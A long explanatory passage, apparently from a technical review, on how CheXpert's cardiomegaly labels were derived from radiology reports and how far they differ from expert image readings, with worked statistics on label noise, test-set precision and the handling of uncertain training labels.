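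The training labels do not follow that rule. Of the 27,000 training images labelled positive for cardiomegaly, only 1,901 are also positive for enlarged cardiomediastinum, and the parent label is less than half as common as its child. In the test set, which radiologists labelled from the images, the parent is more common. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) counts 253 test studies with an enlarged cardiomediastinum and 151 with cardiomegaly. The paper explains that the radiologists who read the images judged every label separately, whereas those who labelled reports by hand were told to mark the most specific finding and leave its parent blank. A classifier trained on CheXpert therefore learns a narrower meaning of "enlarged cardiomediastinum" than the one used in the test set.

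Radiologists also agree more about cardiomegaly than about enlarged cardiomediastinum. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected new readings of CheXpert images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for cardiomegaly and 0.36 for enlarged cardiomediastinum. They attribute the lower value to that label's vague definition. The high agreement on cardiomegaly shows that readers share a standard for calling a heart enlarged, but the standard may still be inaccurate.

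### Most negatives are silences

Irvin and colleagues give the following counts for cardiomegaly in the training set.

| Label | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 23,002 | 12.26% |
| Uncertain | 6,597 | 3.52% |
| Negative | 158,042 | 84.23% |

The counts in the table add up to 187,641, the number of studies in the training set. But many reports never mention heart size, and the software gives those a blank label. The table has no row for blanks, so the negative count must include them.

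Garbin and colleagues separate explicit negatives, where the report rules out cardiomegaly, from cases where the report doesn't mention it. They count images instead of studies and find 27,000 positive, 8,087 uncertain, 11,116 explicitly negative and 177,211 with no mention. Only 5.9% of the images that would be negative in the shorter table are explicitly negative. If the proportion is the same for studies, about 9,300 of that table's 158,042 negatives are explicit.

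Radiologists explicitly rule out some other findings much more often. A quarter of the training images have an explicit negative label for pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, compared with 5% for cardiomegaly. The cardiomegaly label may be blank even when the report describes a normal heart. In an example from Irvin and colleagues, the report contains the phrase "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette". The software marked enlarged cardiomediastinum as negative but left cardiomegaly blank, although an enlarged heart would hardly fit that description.

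The data files distinguish blank labels from explicit negatives, so a developer can drop the images with blanks. But that would discard 79% of the images, and 71% of the remaining images with a definite label would be positive for cardiomegaly. Counting blanks as negative keeps the images with blanks but treats a report that doesn't mention cardiomegaly as evidence of a normal heart.

### The two expert-read sets

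Before CheXpert, most developers tested their models on ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health. Software had labelled both its training and test images, which Irvin and colleagues considered a poor basis for comparing models. A classifier can score higher by repeating errors in the test labels. For example, Jain and colleagues note that intensive care reports often don't mention an enlarged heart if it has not changed. A classifier trained on such reports might learn to give low cardiomegaly scores to patients with many tubes, and it would score well for this on test labels taken from similar reports.

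CheXpert's validation and test sets avoid this problem because radiologists labeled them from the images alone, without reports, patient histories or earlier radiographs. For each finding, each radiologist chose one of four answers: present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent. Irvin and colleagues counted the first two answers as positive and the last two as negative, then took the majority vote.

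The order of those steps affects the result. Suppose two of three readers answer "uncertain but likely" and the third answers "absent". The votes become yes, yes and no, so the image counts as positive although no reader answered "present". If one reader answers "present" and two answer "uncertain but unlikely", the image counts as negative. The final label doesn't record the readers' uncertainty in either case, so a classifier gets no credit for giving such an image a score near the middle.

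Three board-certified radiologists read the 200 validation studies, which Irvin and colleagues had picked at random, one per patient. Eight radiologists read the 500 test studies. The majority vote of five is the reference standard, and the answers of the other three are used to measure human performance.

The five radiologists whose majority vote set the test labels included all three who had labeled the validation set. Irvin and colleagues also used the validation set to choose their final model, so any habit those three shared, such as a tendency to call borderline hearts enlarged, could have influenced both the choice of model and its test score. This could have given the model an advantage over the three radiologists it was compared with.

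Cardiomegaly is much more common in the expert readings than in the training labels. It is positive in 68 of the 234 validation images (29.1%) and 151 of the 500 test studies (30.2%). At the training rate, 500 studies would contain about 61 positives, or 79 if every uncertain label were counted as positive. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The panel had to judge the heart on every image, whereas a radiologist writing a report could leave it out. Of the newer readings by Sharma and colleagues, 33.7% mention cardiomegaly, which is closer to the panel's rate.

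The higher prevalence also makes a classifier's positive results look more reliable. The hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would have a positive predictive value of 63% on CheXpert's test set, up from 35% at the lower prevalence.

### How precise a score can be

The training set is huge, but the precision of a score depends on the number of test patients. For an AUROC of A, measured on P positive and N negative cases, a standard approximation is

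variance = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N),

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positive cases both score higher than one negative case, and Q₂ the chance that one positive case scores higher than two negative ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For cardiomegaly, it comes out as follows.

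| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 68 images | 151 studies |
| Negative cases | 166 images | 349 studies |
| Margin on an AUROC of 0.90 | ±0.05 | ±0.03 |
| Margin on a sensitivity of 80% | ±10 points | ±6 points |

The validation margins are slightly too narrow because some patients appear in more than one image. They are close to those Irvin and colleagues report for their best cardiomegaly model, which scored 0.854 on the validation set, with a 95% interval from 0.800 to 0.909.

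Two models tested on the same patients can be compared more precisely than their separate margins of error would imply, because a difficult image tends to lower both scores. Subgroup results are a bigger problem because they include fewer patients. For example, if 30 of the 151 positive patients had a pacemaker, the margin on a sensitivity of 80% among them would be about 14 points. A classifier could do noticeably worse in patients without a device, and the difference might not be detectable in the test set.

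### The competition and the test labels

Stanford released CheXpert with a public competition. AuntMinnie's *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI* reported that teams submitted executable code, which the organisers ran on the 500 test studies. Teams did not receive the test images. By March 2021 there had been 167 submissions, and people with 6,430 different email addresses had downloaded the data.

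The leaderboard on Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXpert?* ranks more than 200 entries, the last from November 2022. Stanford's baseline scored 0.907 in January 2019. The top score is 0.930, which one team reached in September 2019 and another in August 2020. These scores are averages over five findings (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion), so they do not show which entry was best at cardiomegaly. The top ten entries scored between 0.927 and 0.930, and testing on a few different patients could easily have changed their order. Luck probably also raised the top score a little, because so many entries were tested on the same 500 patients.

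While the test labels were secret, researchers outside the competition often needed another way to evaluate their models. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) used the validation set, which has 68 positive images, and called it the CheXpert test set. A reader comparing papers therefore has to check which set a "CheXpert test" score refers to.

The competition has since closed, and Stanford ML Group has published the test labels, so anyone can now measure a model on all 500 studies. This also makes it easier for a developer to test many versions and report the best one.

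### CheXpert Plus and later additions

The original release had labels but no reports, and its images were JPEG files. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) added 187,711 reports and the images in DICOM, the format hospitals use. Chambon and colleagues list 223,462 images. This equals the number of original training and validation images minus the 186 they report as missing because they could not recover the reports, so the new release evidently does not cover the test set.

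Researchers can use the reports to check what a radiologist wrote about the heart instead of relying on a label. Nearly every report has an impression, the summary from which the original software took its labels. Only 47,328 have a findings section, where a radiologist lists observations in detail. A team of 25 to 30 people spent a year removing names, dates and other identifying information. They replaced about 850,000 such items with invented ones, so that any real detail they had missed would be hard to spot.

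The DICOM files have up to 47 items of technical information, including the view, the equipment's manufacturer and the pixel spacing, which is needed to measure the heart's shadow in centimetres. The items do not include the distance from the X-ray source to the detector, so researchers cannot use them to correct the magnification of an AP view.

Chambon and colleagues also published the code that turns the new files into the old JPEGs. Its last step before saving is histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values to increase contrast. The JPEGs have all been treated this way, so a hospital using a classifier trained on them would have to treat its own images similarly first.

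For each patient, CheXpert Plus gives age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance type, body mass index, whether the patient has died and whether they need an interpreter. Researchers can use these to test whether a classifier works equally well for different groups. The insurance information dates from February 2024, years after the radiographs, so it is a rough guide to a patient's circumstances when the images were taken.

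Other groups have added annotations. *CheXmask* (2023) provides 657,566 anatomical outlines for CheXpert and four other collections. A neural network drew the outlines, and physicians checked some of them. Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging (AIMI) offers CheXlocalize, for which radiologists outlined ten findings by hand on CheXpert's validation and test images. Researchers can use these outlines to check whether a classifier that reports cardiomegaly is responding to the heart or to something elsewhere in the image.

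CheXthought is the largest addition of 2026. Sharma and colleagues recruited 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to read 50,312 images from CheXpert Plus. The readers explained their reasoning aloud while tracing the relevant parts of the image with a cursor, and produced 103,592 readings. More than one person read 22,712 of the images, so developers can see where readers disagree. Such disagreements are not visible in the majority votes of the older test sets. But trainees and fellows supplied nearly two-thirds of the readings, so the collection does not replace the test set's panel of board-certified radiologists.

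CheXpert is free to download from Stanford AIMI's website, but its licence allows only non-commercial, non-clinical research. The agreement for CheXpert Plus also prohibits commercial use and sharing copies. Stanford's ethics board approved the original collection and waived individual consent because the data no longer identified the patients. There is no procedure for removing a patient's images.

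## How labels are taken from radiology reports, and how far they match the images

A cardiomegaly label taken from a report can be wrong because the software misread the report, or because the report differs from what radiologists see on the image. Most labelling research has tried to reduce misreading, and the best programs now read reports about as well as radiologists do. For cardiomegaly, though, the larger source of error is the difference between report and image, which more accurate reading does not remove.

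### The CheXpert labeller

Irvin and colleagues built the software that produced CheXpert's training labels. It applies hand-written rules in three stages. The first stage searches the report's impression for phrases from a long list, compiled by radiologists, of the many ways to name each finding. Every match counts as a mention.

The next stage classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. A parser works out the grammar of the sentence, so that the "no" in "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" applies to both findings. The software then checks the mention against a set of rules for uncertainty, then a set for negation, then a second set for uncertainty. The first match decides the class, and a mention that matches no rule is classified as positive.

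Finally, the software combines the mentions into one label per finding. Any positive mention makes the finding positive. Without one, any uncertain mention makes it uncertain. A finding with only negative mentions is negative, and a finding with no mentions is left blank. An impression that contained both "mild cardiomegaly" and "heart size is stable" would therefore be positive for cardiomegaly.

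The order of the rules matters for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax". One negation rule treats whatever follows "exclude" as absent, which would label pneumothorax negative. But an earlier rule matches "cannot exclude", so the software marks pneumothorax as uncertain before it applies the negation rules.

"Heart size is stable" also produces an uncertain label, this time for cardiomegaly. The phrase means that the heart's size, whether normal or enlarged, has not changed since the previous radiograph. The uncertain label therefore covers reports that leave out information as well as those where the radiologist was in doubt. It also covers borderline hearts, described in phrases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". Irvin and colleagues believe these borderline cases account for most of the uncertain cardiomegaly labels.

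The phrase "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" leaves cardiomegaly blank because the software matches it only to enlarged cardiomediastinum, which it marks as negative.

### How well the rules read

To test the labeller, Irvin and colleagues asked two radiologists to label 1,000 reports by hand. Each report came from a different patient, and none of these patients' reports had helped to develop the rules. The radiologists settled their disagreements by discussion. The test used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

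F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

A perfect F1 score is 1. Irvin and colleagues also ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) labeller behind ChestX-ray14 on the same reports for comparison. The results for cardiomegaly were as follows.

| Task | CheXpert labeller | NIH labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a mention | 0.973 | 0.647 |
| Recognising a negative | 0.909 | 0.000 |
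| Recognising uncertainty | 0.727 | 0.211 |

An F1 of 0 means that the NIH labeller correctly identified none of the reports that ruled out cardiomegaly. It relied on general tools for recognising medical terms, which worked poorly on Stanford's reports. The CheXpert labeller had an advantage because its developers wrote the rules for those reports. Its scores for negatives and uncertainty also rest on few examples. About 4% of CheXpert's reports explicitly rule out cardiomegaly and 3.5% are uncertain about it, which would be roughly 40 and 35 of the 1,000 reports.

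A labeller's developers can also overestimate its accuracy. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, later studies found the ChestX-ray14 labels to be much less accurate than first reported.

### CheXbert

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, replaced the rules with a neural network. They took a version of BERT, an early language model, that was already trained on medical abstracts and clinical notes. They trained it to reproduce the CheXpert labeller's output on about 190,000 reports, then trained it further on the 1,000 hand-labelled ones. They enlarged this small set with reworded copies, made by using software to translate each report into German and back. The copies improved the results despite some errors. "Chest" sometimes came back as "breast", and a physician found a major change of meaning in 14 of 100 copies.

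On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, CheXbert had an F1 of 0.815 for cardiomegaly, 0.051 higher than the CheXpert labeller. CheXbert's average F1 over all 14 labels was 0.798, compared with 0.805 for one radiologist scored against another, so there was little room for improvement on this measure.

Several of the reports that CheXbert read correctly and the rules did not concern the heart.

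| Wording in the report | CheXpert labeller | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|
| "Heart is mildly enlarged" | Blank | Positive |
| "Heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" | Positive | Negative |
| "Unchanged size and aspect of the cardiac silhouette" | Positive | Uncertain |

The rules missed the first phrase because their list contained "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone. In the second, they detected a mention but no negation. The third means much the same as "heart size is stable", yet the rules labelled it differently. They also missed the misspelling "cariomegaly". A version of the network trained only on the rules' output recognised it, so the network had learned to do more than copy the rules.

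### Language-model labellers

Large language models can label reports from written instructions, without training on labelled examples. In *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (2023), GPT-4 scored 93.0 out of 100 on a test of disease labels, compared with 73.6 for CheXbert. GPT-4's score rose to 97.9 with ten similar examples in its instructions.

Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, trained a language model with 464 million parameters (adjustable weights) and tested it on the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. It did no better than CheXbert on cardiomegaly, with an F1 of 0.856 against 0.860 for CheXbert and 0.814 for the CheXpert labeller. Smit and colleagues reported an F1 of only 0.815 for CheXbert on the same reports, so F1 scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Abdullah and Kim expect their model to do better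 on long reports because it can take in 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while CheXbert can take in only 512. That would make almost no difference on CheXpert, where only three impressions are longer than 512 tokens.

More recent language models can check existing labels. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 findings. The new labels agreed with the original labels 96.4% of the time, and radiologists reviewed the roughly 16,000 disagreements. On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, a majority vote of several language models was more accurate than the original labels or any single model.

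Developers can also use a large model's labels to train a small, fast labeller. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used a language model to label reports, corrected the labels with further processing, and trained a BERT-based labeller on the result. This approach follows CheXGPT, an earlier labeller whose 13 findings include a widened mediastinum but not cardiomegaly.

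Older labellers remain in wide use, and they often disagree on cardiomegaly. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* reports a disagreement rate between the CheXpert labeller and CheXbert of 39.1% for cardiomegaly in MIMIC-CXR, compared with 10.1% for atelectasis. In reports from American veterans' hospitals, the rate for cardiomegaly was 13.7%. A labeller's accuracy evidently depends on how a hospital's radiologists write their reports.

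*Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?* (2025) compared these two labellers with four other systems, including commercial ones from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on 95,008 reports about children. For cardiomegaly, accuracy ranged from 56% to 80%. Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of the same six systems, so a correct label counted as an error when the majority was wrong.

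### What reports leave out

Even an automatic labeller that made no reading errors would give many enlarged hearts the wrong label. Jain and colleagues showed this with CheXpert's 500 test studies. A radiologist labelled the impression of each report by hand without seeing the image, and the researchers compared these labels with the majority vote of five radiologists who saw only the image. No software read the reports, so automatic labelling errors caused none of the disagreement.

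For cardiomegaly, kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.290 to 0.344, and F1 was 0.422 to 0.463. The lower figures come from counting every uncertain report as disagreeing with the image, and the higher ones from counting it as agreeing. In 101 studies, the heart was enlarged on the image but not according to the report, and in 15 it was the other way round. The following table is derived from those counts and the totals of 151 positive and 349 negative images, with uncertain reports counted as agreeing.

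| | Enlarged on the image | Not enlarged on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Positive report label | 50 | 15 |
| Negative or blank report label | 101 | 334 |

Even on this generous count, the reports identify only a third of the enlarged hearts. A positive report label is fairly reliable, since the panel agreed with 50 of the 65 positive labels. At most 13% of the test reports are positive, which is close to the rate in the training set. The higher rate in the test labels therefore comes from reading the images rather than from a different mix of patients.

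Jain and colleagues asked a radiologist to explain the disagreements. One reason was that radiologists tend not to mention an unchanged heart in intensive care reports. One such report described a possible collapse or infection at the base of the left lung but did not mention the heart, which the panel considered enlarged. Other reports mentioned cardiomegaly only in the findings section, which the radiologist labelling them did not see.

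The labels can omit normal hearts in the same way. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report whose findings section describes the heart as normal in size but whose impression is one sentence about pneumonia. A labeller that read only the impression would leave cardiomegaly blank. Newer labellers could read both sections, but only about a quarter of the reports in CheXpert Plus have a findings section, and no labeller can identify an enlarged heart that the radiologist didn't mention.

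Radiologists writing reports also have the patient's history and earlier images, which the panel did not. For pleural effusion, this produced the opposite pattern, with 65 studies positive in the report but negative on the image, and only 11 the reverse. Reports often described a "decreased" or "trace residual" effusion that someone without the earlier image would not have noticed. Earlier images therefore make radiologists more likely to mention a small effusion but less likely to mention a heart that has been large for years.

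### A more extreme result from Boston

Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, found an even larger gap between labels and radiologists' judgments in MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists reviewed the images and reports from 2,160 studies and judged the heart enlarged in 1,080. MIMIC-CXR's labels were positive for only 14 of these (1.3%). Among the 1,066 studies the labels missed, the report ruled out cardiomegaly in only 55 and did not mention it in the other 1,011. Of those 1,011 studies, 979 were labelled "no finding".

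The 1.3% is not a reliable estimate for the whole collection, because the researchers left out portable radiographs and patients who had been in intensive care, and matched positive with negative studies so that half the sample was positive. Of the sampled studies, 1,998 had the label "no finding" and only 16, less than 1%, had a positive label for cardiomegaly, compared with 15.7% for MIMIC-CXR as a whole in the study of veterans' radiographs. The audit still shows that omission is common outside intensive care too. In these patients, it is less likely that the radiologist left out the heart because it was unchanged since the previous day's radiograph. Some of the hearts may have been so close to normal that the original radiologist did not think them worth mentioning.

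### Whether the image label is better

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the image label should be taken as the truth, as it is in most studies of this gap. Two radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 radiographs without seeing the reports, and the 650 reports without seeing the radiographs. For four lung findings, the kappas for agreement between them were 0.80 to 0.94 on the reports but only 0.15 to 0.67 on the images. Without the patient's history, it was often hard to decide what a pale area of lung meant. The four findings did not include cardiomegaly because there were too few cases.

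Clinical history helps less in judging cardiomegaly than in judging pneumonia, for example, because the width of the heart is visible on the image, but it can still help. A radiologist who knows that a patient had a normal echocardiogram last week has good reason to ignore a wide outline on an AP view, and the panel had no such information. The image label is the better reference for whether the outline looks enlarged, but not necessarily for whether the heart is enlarged.

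### How often radiologists disagree

Random disagreement between radiologists cannot explain most of the gap. It would turn some positives into negatives and some negatives into positives, but 101 of the errors in the 500 test studies went in one direction and only 15 in the other. Radiologists also agreed closely about cardiomegaly in the CheXthought readings. Different thresholds could still explain some of the gap, especially for borderline hearts.

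Rafferty and Rajan had two board-certified radiologists check the labels for a sample of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images. For cardiomegaly, one agreed with CheXpert's label in 50% of cases and the other in 65%. For MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 80% and 95%. Across all the findings they checked, the two radiologists disagreed with each other on 23 of the 120 CheXpert images.

Those percentages are imprecise. If the 120 images were divided equally among the study's six findings, only 20 were for cardiomegaly, and the margin of error on 65% is about 21 points. The radiologists also had to accept or reject an existing label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it than if they had labeled the images themselves. Even so, each of the two radiologists rejected at least a third of the labels, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.973 for finding mentions unless most of the error comes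 from the reports.

### VisualCheXbert

Jain and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch between report labels and image labels with VisualCheXbert, a program that predicts the image label from the text of the report. They had too few images with expert labels to train it, so they used an image classifier in place of the experts. They trained the classifier on CheXpert and ran it on the radiographs in MIMIC-CXR to get a probability for each of the 14 labels. They then trained a BERT model to predict those probabilities from the report's impression alone. Finally, they used logistic regression to combine the model's 14 outputs into a yes or no for each finding.

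VisualCheXbert's F1 for cardiomegaly against the image labels was 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the CheXpert labeller, a gain of 0.16 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.25). Its labels also matched the images better than those of the radiologist who had labelled the same reports by hand.

A program can do this because the rest of a report contains clues about the heart. For example, heart failure enlarges the heart and also causes fluid in the lungs, so an enlarged heart is more likely when the report mentions fluid. Jain and colleagues achieved much of the gain without a new language model, by applying a logistic regression to the CheXpert labeller's existing 14 labels. This raised the F1 for cardiomegaly from 0.46 to 0.56.

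Labels made this way could teach a classifier shortcuts. If the program infers an enlarged heart from fluid in the lungs, a classifier trained on its labels may do the same and misclassify patients who have only one of the two. The image classifier that supplied the training targets was itself trained on CheXpert's report labels, so any shortcut it used could carry over too.

### What label errors do to a trained classifier

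It may seem surprising that a classifier can learn anything useful from labels that miss two-thirds of the enlarged hearts. Let p be the probability that the panel would call a heart enlarged, given the image. Let a be the share of enlarged hearts with a positive report label, and b the share of other hearts with one. If a and b are the same for all patients, a classifier that fits the report labels perfectly will return

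b + (a − b) × p.

This rises with p as long as a is larger than b, so the classifier ranks patients in the right order and its AUROC against the panel is not reduced. But its probabilities are far too low. In the 500 test studies, a is 50/151, or 0.33, and b is 15/349, or 0.04. A heart that is 90% likely to be enlarged would get a score of 0.30. One that is certain to be enlarged would get 0.33, so at the default threshold of 0.5 the classifier would never report cardiomegaly.

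The ranking goes wrong when a, the chance that an enlarged heart is labeled positive, varies between patients. This would happen if radiologists mentioned enlarged hearts less often in intensive care. Suppose a is 0.15 there and 0.50 on other wards, and b, the chance that a heart of normal size is labeled positive, is 0.04 in both. An intensive care patient with a 90% chance of having an enlarged heart would get a score of 0.14, while a patient on another ward with a 40% chance would get 0.22. A classifier can learn this difference between wards from the tubes and wires in the image, and more training data from the same hospital would only make it learn the difference more precisely.

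In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) directly tested the effect of different labels. They trained the same type of network on CheXpert with each set of labels and scored the classifiers against the panel.

| Training labels | F1 of the labels | AUROC of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeller, uncertain as negative | 0.44 | 0.82 |
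| CheXpert labeller, uncertain as positive | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| CheXbert, uncertain as negative | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| CheXbert, uncertain as positive | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| VisualCheXbert | 0.62 | 0.83 |

CheXbert extracts labels from reports more accurately than the rule-based labeler, but its labels match the images no better, and the classifiers trained on them did not improve. VisualCheXbert's labels match the images much better, but the classifier's AUROC rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, well within the margin of error. The formula predicts roughly this result if most omissions have little to do with how the image looks. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the logistic regression in VisualCheXbert was trained on the labels of the same 500 studies used for testing.

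Other findings gained more, and the average AUROC over eight labels rose from 0.84 to 0.88. The change was most striking for enlarged cardiomediastinum. The classifier scored 0.30 when trained on the CheXpert labeller's output with uncertain labels counted as positive, and 0.85 when trained on VisualCheXbert's labels. Guessing would score 0.5. The low score probably arose because few training images with cardiomegaly were labelled positive for enlarged cardiomediastinum, its parent label, so the classifier learned to treat a large heart as evidence against it.

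### What label errors do to a measured score

Faulty labels in a test set distort even a perfect classifier's score. If a program agreed with the panel on all 500 test images but a hospital scored it against the report labels, the program would flag 50 of the 65 studies with a positive report label and clear 334 of the other 435. Its measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 77%.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated labelling errors by language models. In one example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the labeller finds all of them but also labels 10% of the healthy patients as positive, adding 900 false positives. A perfect classifier would flag only the 1,000 real cases among the 1,900 patients labelled positive, so its sensitivity would appear to be 53%. When a finding is rare,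 a low rate of false positive labels can therefore distort measured performance more than a high rate of missed cases.

The measured score can be too low or too high, depending on whether the classifier and the labeller make the same mistakes. Chavoshi and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, tested with a labeller that is right 90% of the time, on a disease that affects 30% of patients. The measured sensitivity is 61.8% if their errors overlap as little as possible and 81.6% if they overlap as much as possible, in which case the measured specificity rises to 95.2%. Errors are likely to overlap when the labeller also supplied the classifier's training labels.

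Changing the reference labels can also change which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked chest radiograph models against the Cambridge image labels and against the report labels. The two rankings were nearly identical for pleural effusion, with a correlation of 0.96. For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among the fine-tuned vision-language models, which learn from images and text together.

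Some researchers still test against automatic labels. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (November 2026) evaluates a language model that checks reports against an image classifier's scores. About three-quarters of its main test cases concern cardiomegaly or atelectasis. A report entered the test only if two automatic labellers agreed on it, but no clinician checked either labeller, and one was instructed to follow the other's conventions.

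## Training on uncertain labels and the comparison with radiologists

Anyone training a cardiomegaly classifier on CheXpert has to decide how to treat the 6,597 studies whose cardiomegaly label is uncertain. They make up 3.5% of the training set, but counting them all as positive would increase the number of positive studies by 29%. Irvin and colleagues trained a baseline model five ways, changing only how they handled uncertain labels, and then compared the best version for each finding with three radiologists.

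### The baseline model

The baseline is a DenseNet-121, which did better in early trials than three other standard image networks. Irvin and colleagues shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels. If an image covers 43 cm, a common detector width, each pixel is about 1.3 mm wide. In a chest 28 cm wide, cardiothoracic ratios of 0.48 and 0.50 differ by about 6 mm of heart width, or four to five pixels, which is just enough to measure a borderline heart.

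Irvin and colleagues trained the network in batches of 16 images for three epochs, or passes through the training set, and saved copies of its weights, called checkpoints, during training. They trained each version three times, kept the ten checkpoints from each run with the best average AUROC over five findings, and averaged the probabilities from all 30. Such an average, called an ensemble, usually does better than its members because their random errors partly cancel out. They chose the checkpoints on the same validation set that they used to compare the five treatments, so all the validation scores are probably a little too high.

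The network scores each image separately and gives a study the highest probability among its views, so a frontal view at 0.35 and a lateral view at 0.55 give 0.55. A patient well enough to stand for a lateral view therefore has two chances of a high score, compared with one for a patient with a single bedside image.

### Five treatments of an uncertain label

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. For a definite label, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The simplest treatment ignores uncertain labels by masking them:

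loss = −Σ m × [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The sum runs over the 14 findings. For each one, p is the network's probability and y is the label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative or blank. The mask m is 0 if the label is uncertain and 1 otherwise.

For example, a study might be positive for pleural effusion, negative for fracture and uncertain for cardiomegaly, and the network might return probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.70. If we leave out the other 11 findings, the effusion adds −ln 0.80, or 0.22, to the loss, and the fracture adds −ln 0.90, or 0.11. Cardiomegaly adds nothing because its label is uncertain, so the loss is 0.33. The network still learns about effusions and fractures from this image, but not about cardiomegaly.

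The other four treatments use a substitute for the missing answer. One maps every uncertain label to 0, and another maps every uncertain label to 1. In self-training, the researchers first train a model that ignores uncertain labels, then replace each uncertain label with that model's probability and train again. The last treatment makes "uncertain" a third class, so the network returns three probabilities for each finding and is trained to predict when a report will be uncertain. When the model is used, it drops the uncertain class and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1.

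The table shows what cardiomegaly adds to the loss in the example. It assumes that the first self-training model returned 0.60, and that the three-class network returns 0.15 for negative, 0.50 for uncertain and 0.35 for positive. Rescaling the negative and positive outputs to sum to 1 gives a positive probability of 0.35/(0.15 + 0.35), or 0.70 again.

| Treatment | Name in the paper | Target | Added loss |
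|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | U-Ignore | None | 0 |
| Map to zero | U-Zeros | 0 | 1.20 |
| Map to one | U-Ones | 1 | 0.36 |
| Self-training | U-SelfTrained | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Third class | U-MultiClass | "Uncertain" | 0.69 |

Mapping to zero penalises the network heavily for an output of 0.70 and pushes it down. Mapping to one pushes it up.

In theory, ignoring uncertain labels, self-training and treating uncertainty as a third class all lead to the same score. Suppose the network cannot tell 100 training images apart, and 30 are positive, 20 uncertain and 50 negative or blank. With enough training, its output for each image settles at the average target, which is 0.30 if uncertain labels become zeros and 0.50 if they become ones. Ignoring the uncertain labels gives 30/80, or 0.375. Self-training gives 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.375, which is also 0.375, and the third class gives the same result through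 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50). Any difference between these three treatments must come from the limits of a real training run, such as which features the network happens to learn, or from chance.

### Validation results

On the 200 validation studies, the five versions had the following AUROCs for cardiomegaly.

| Treatment | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.828 | 0.769 to 0.888 |
| Map to zero | 0.840 | 0.783 to 0.897 |
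| Map to one | 0.832 | 0.773 to 0.890 |
| Self-training | 0.831 | 0.770 to 0.891 |
| Third class | 0.854 | 0.800 to 0.909 |

The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, but all five versions were tested on the same patients, so a paired test can detect smaller differences than a comparison of the intervals can. Irvin and colleagues used DeLong's test, which is designed for two AUROCs from the same cases, to compare the best and worst treatments of uncertain labels. Treating them as a third class was significantly better than ignoring them (p < 0.01). This was the only pair they tested for cardiomegaly.

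Their explanation is that most uncertain cardiomegaly labels belong to borderline hearts. Ignoring these labels leaves the hardest cases out of training, whereas treating uncertain labels as a third class makes the model learn what a borderline heart looks like. Other uncertain labels come from phrases such as "stable cardiac contours", and labeling these cases 0 or 1 adds information that is not in the report.

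The validation set is too small to test this explanation. If its reports resembled the training reports, only about seven of the 200 would have an uncertain cardiomegaly label. The panel's labels don't identify borderline hearts either, because they record only yes or no. There are at most 68 positive cases, so moving one enlarged heart from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises the AUROC by at least 0.015. Two such moves would raise it by more than the difference of 0.026.

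The significance test is also weaker than it appears. Five treatments make ten pairs, and the researchers chose to test the pair with the largest gap after seeing the scores. They corrected for testing several findings, but apparently not for this choice. DeLong's test also treats each model as fixed, so it doesn't account for whether retraining would change the order. The explanation is plausible, since borderline hearts are common and difficult, but the result supports it only weakly.

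A network with a third class would also learn different things from the two kinds of phrase. "Minimal cardiac enlargement" describes the heart, but a radiologist can call a heart "stable" only if the patient has had an earlier radiograph. A network that learns to predict the second kind of phrase may be learning to recognise patients who have many radiographs, such as those in intensive care.

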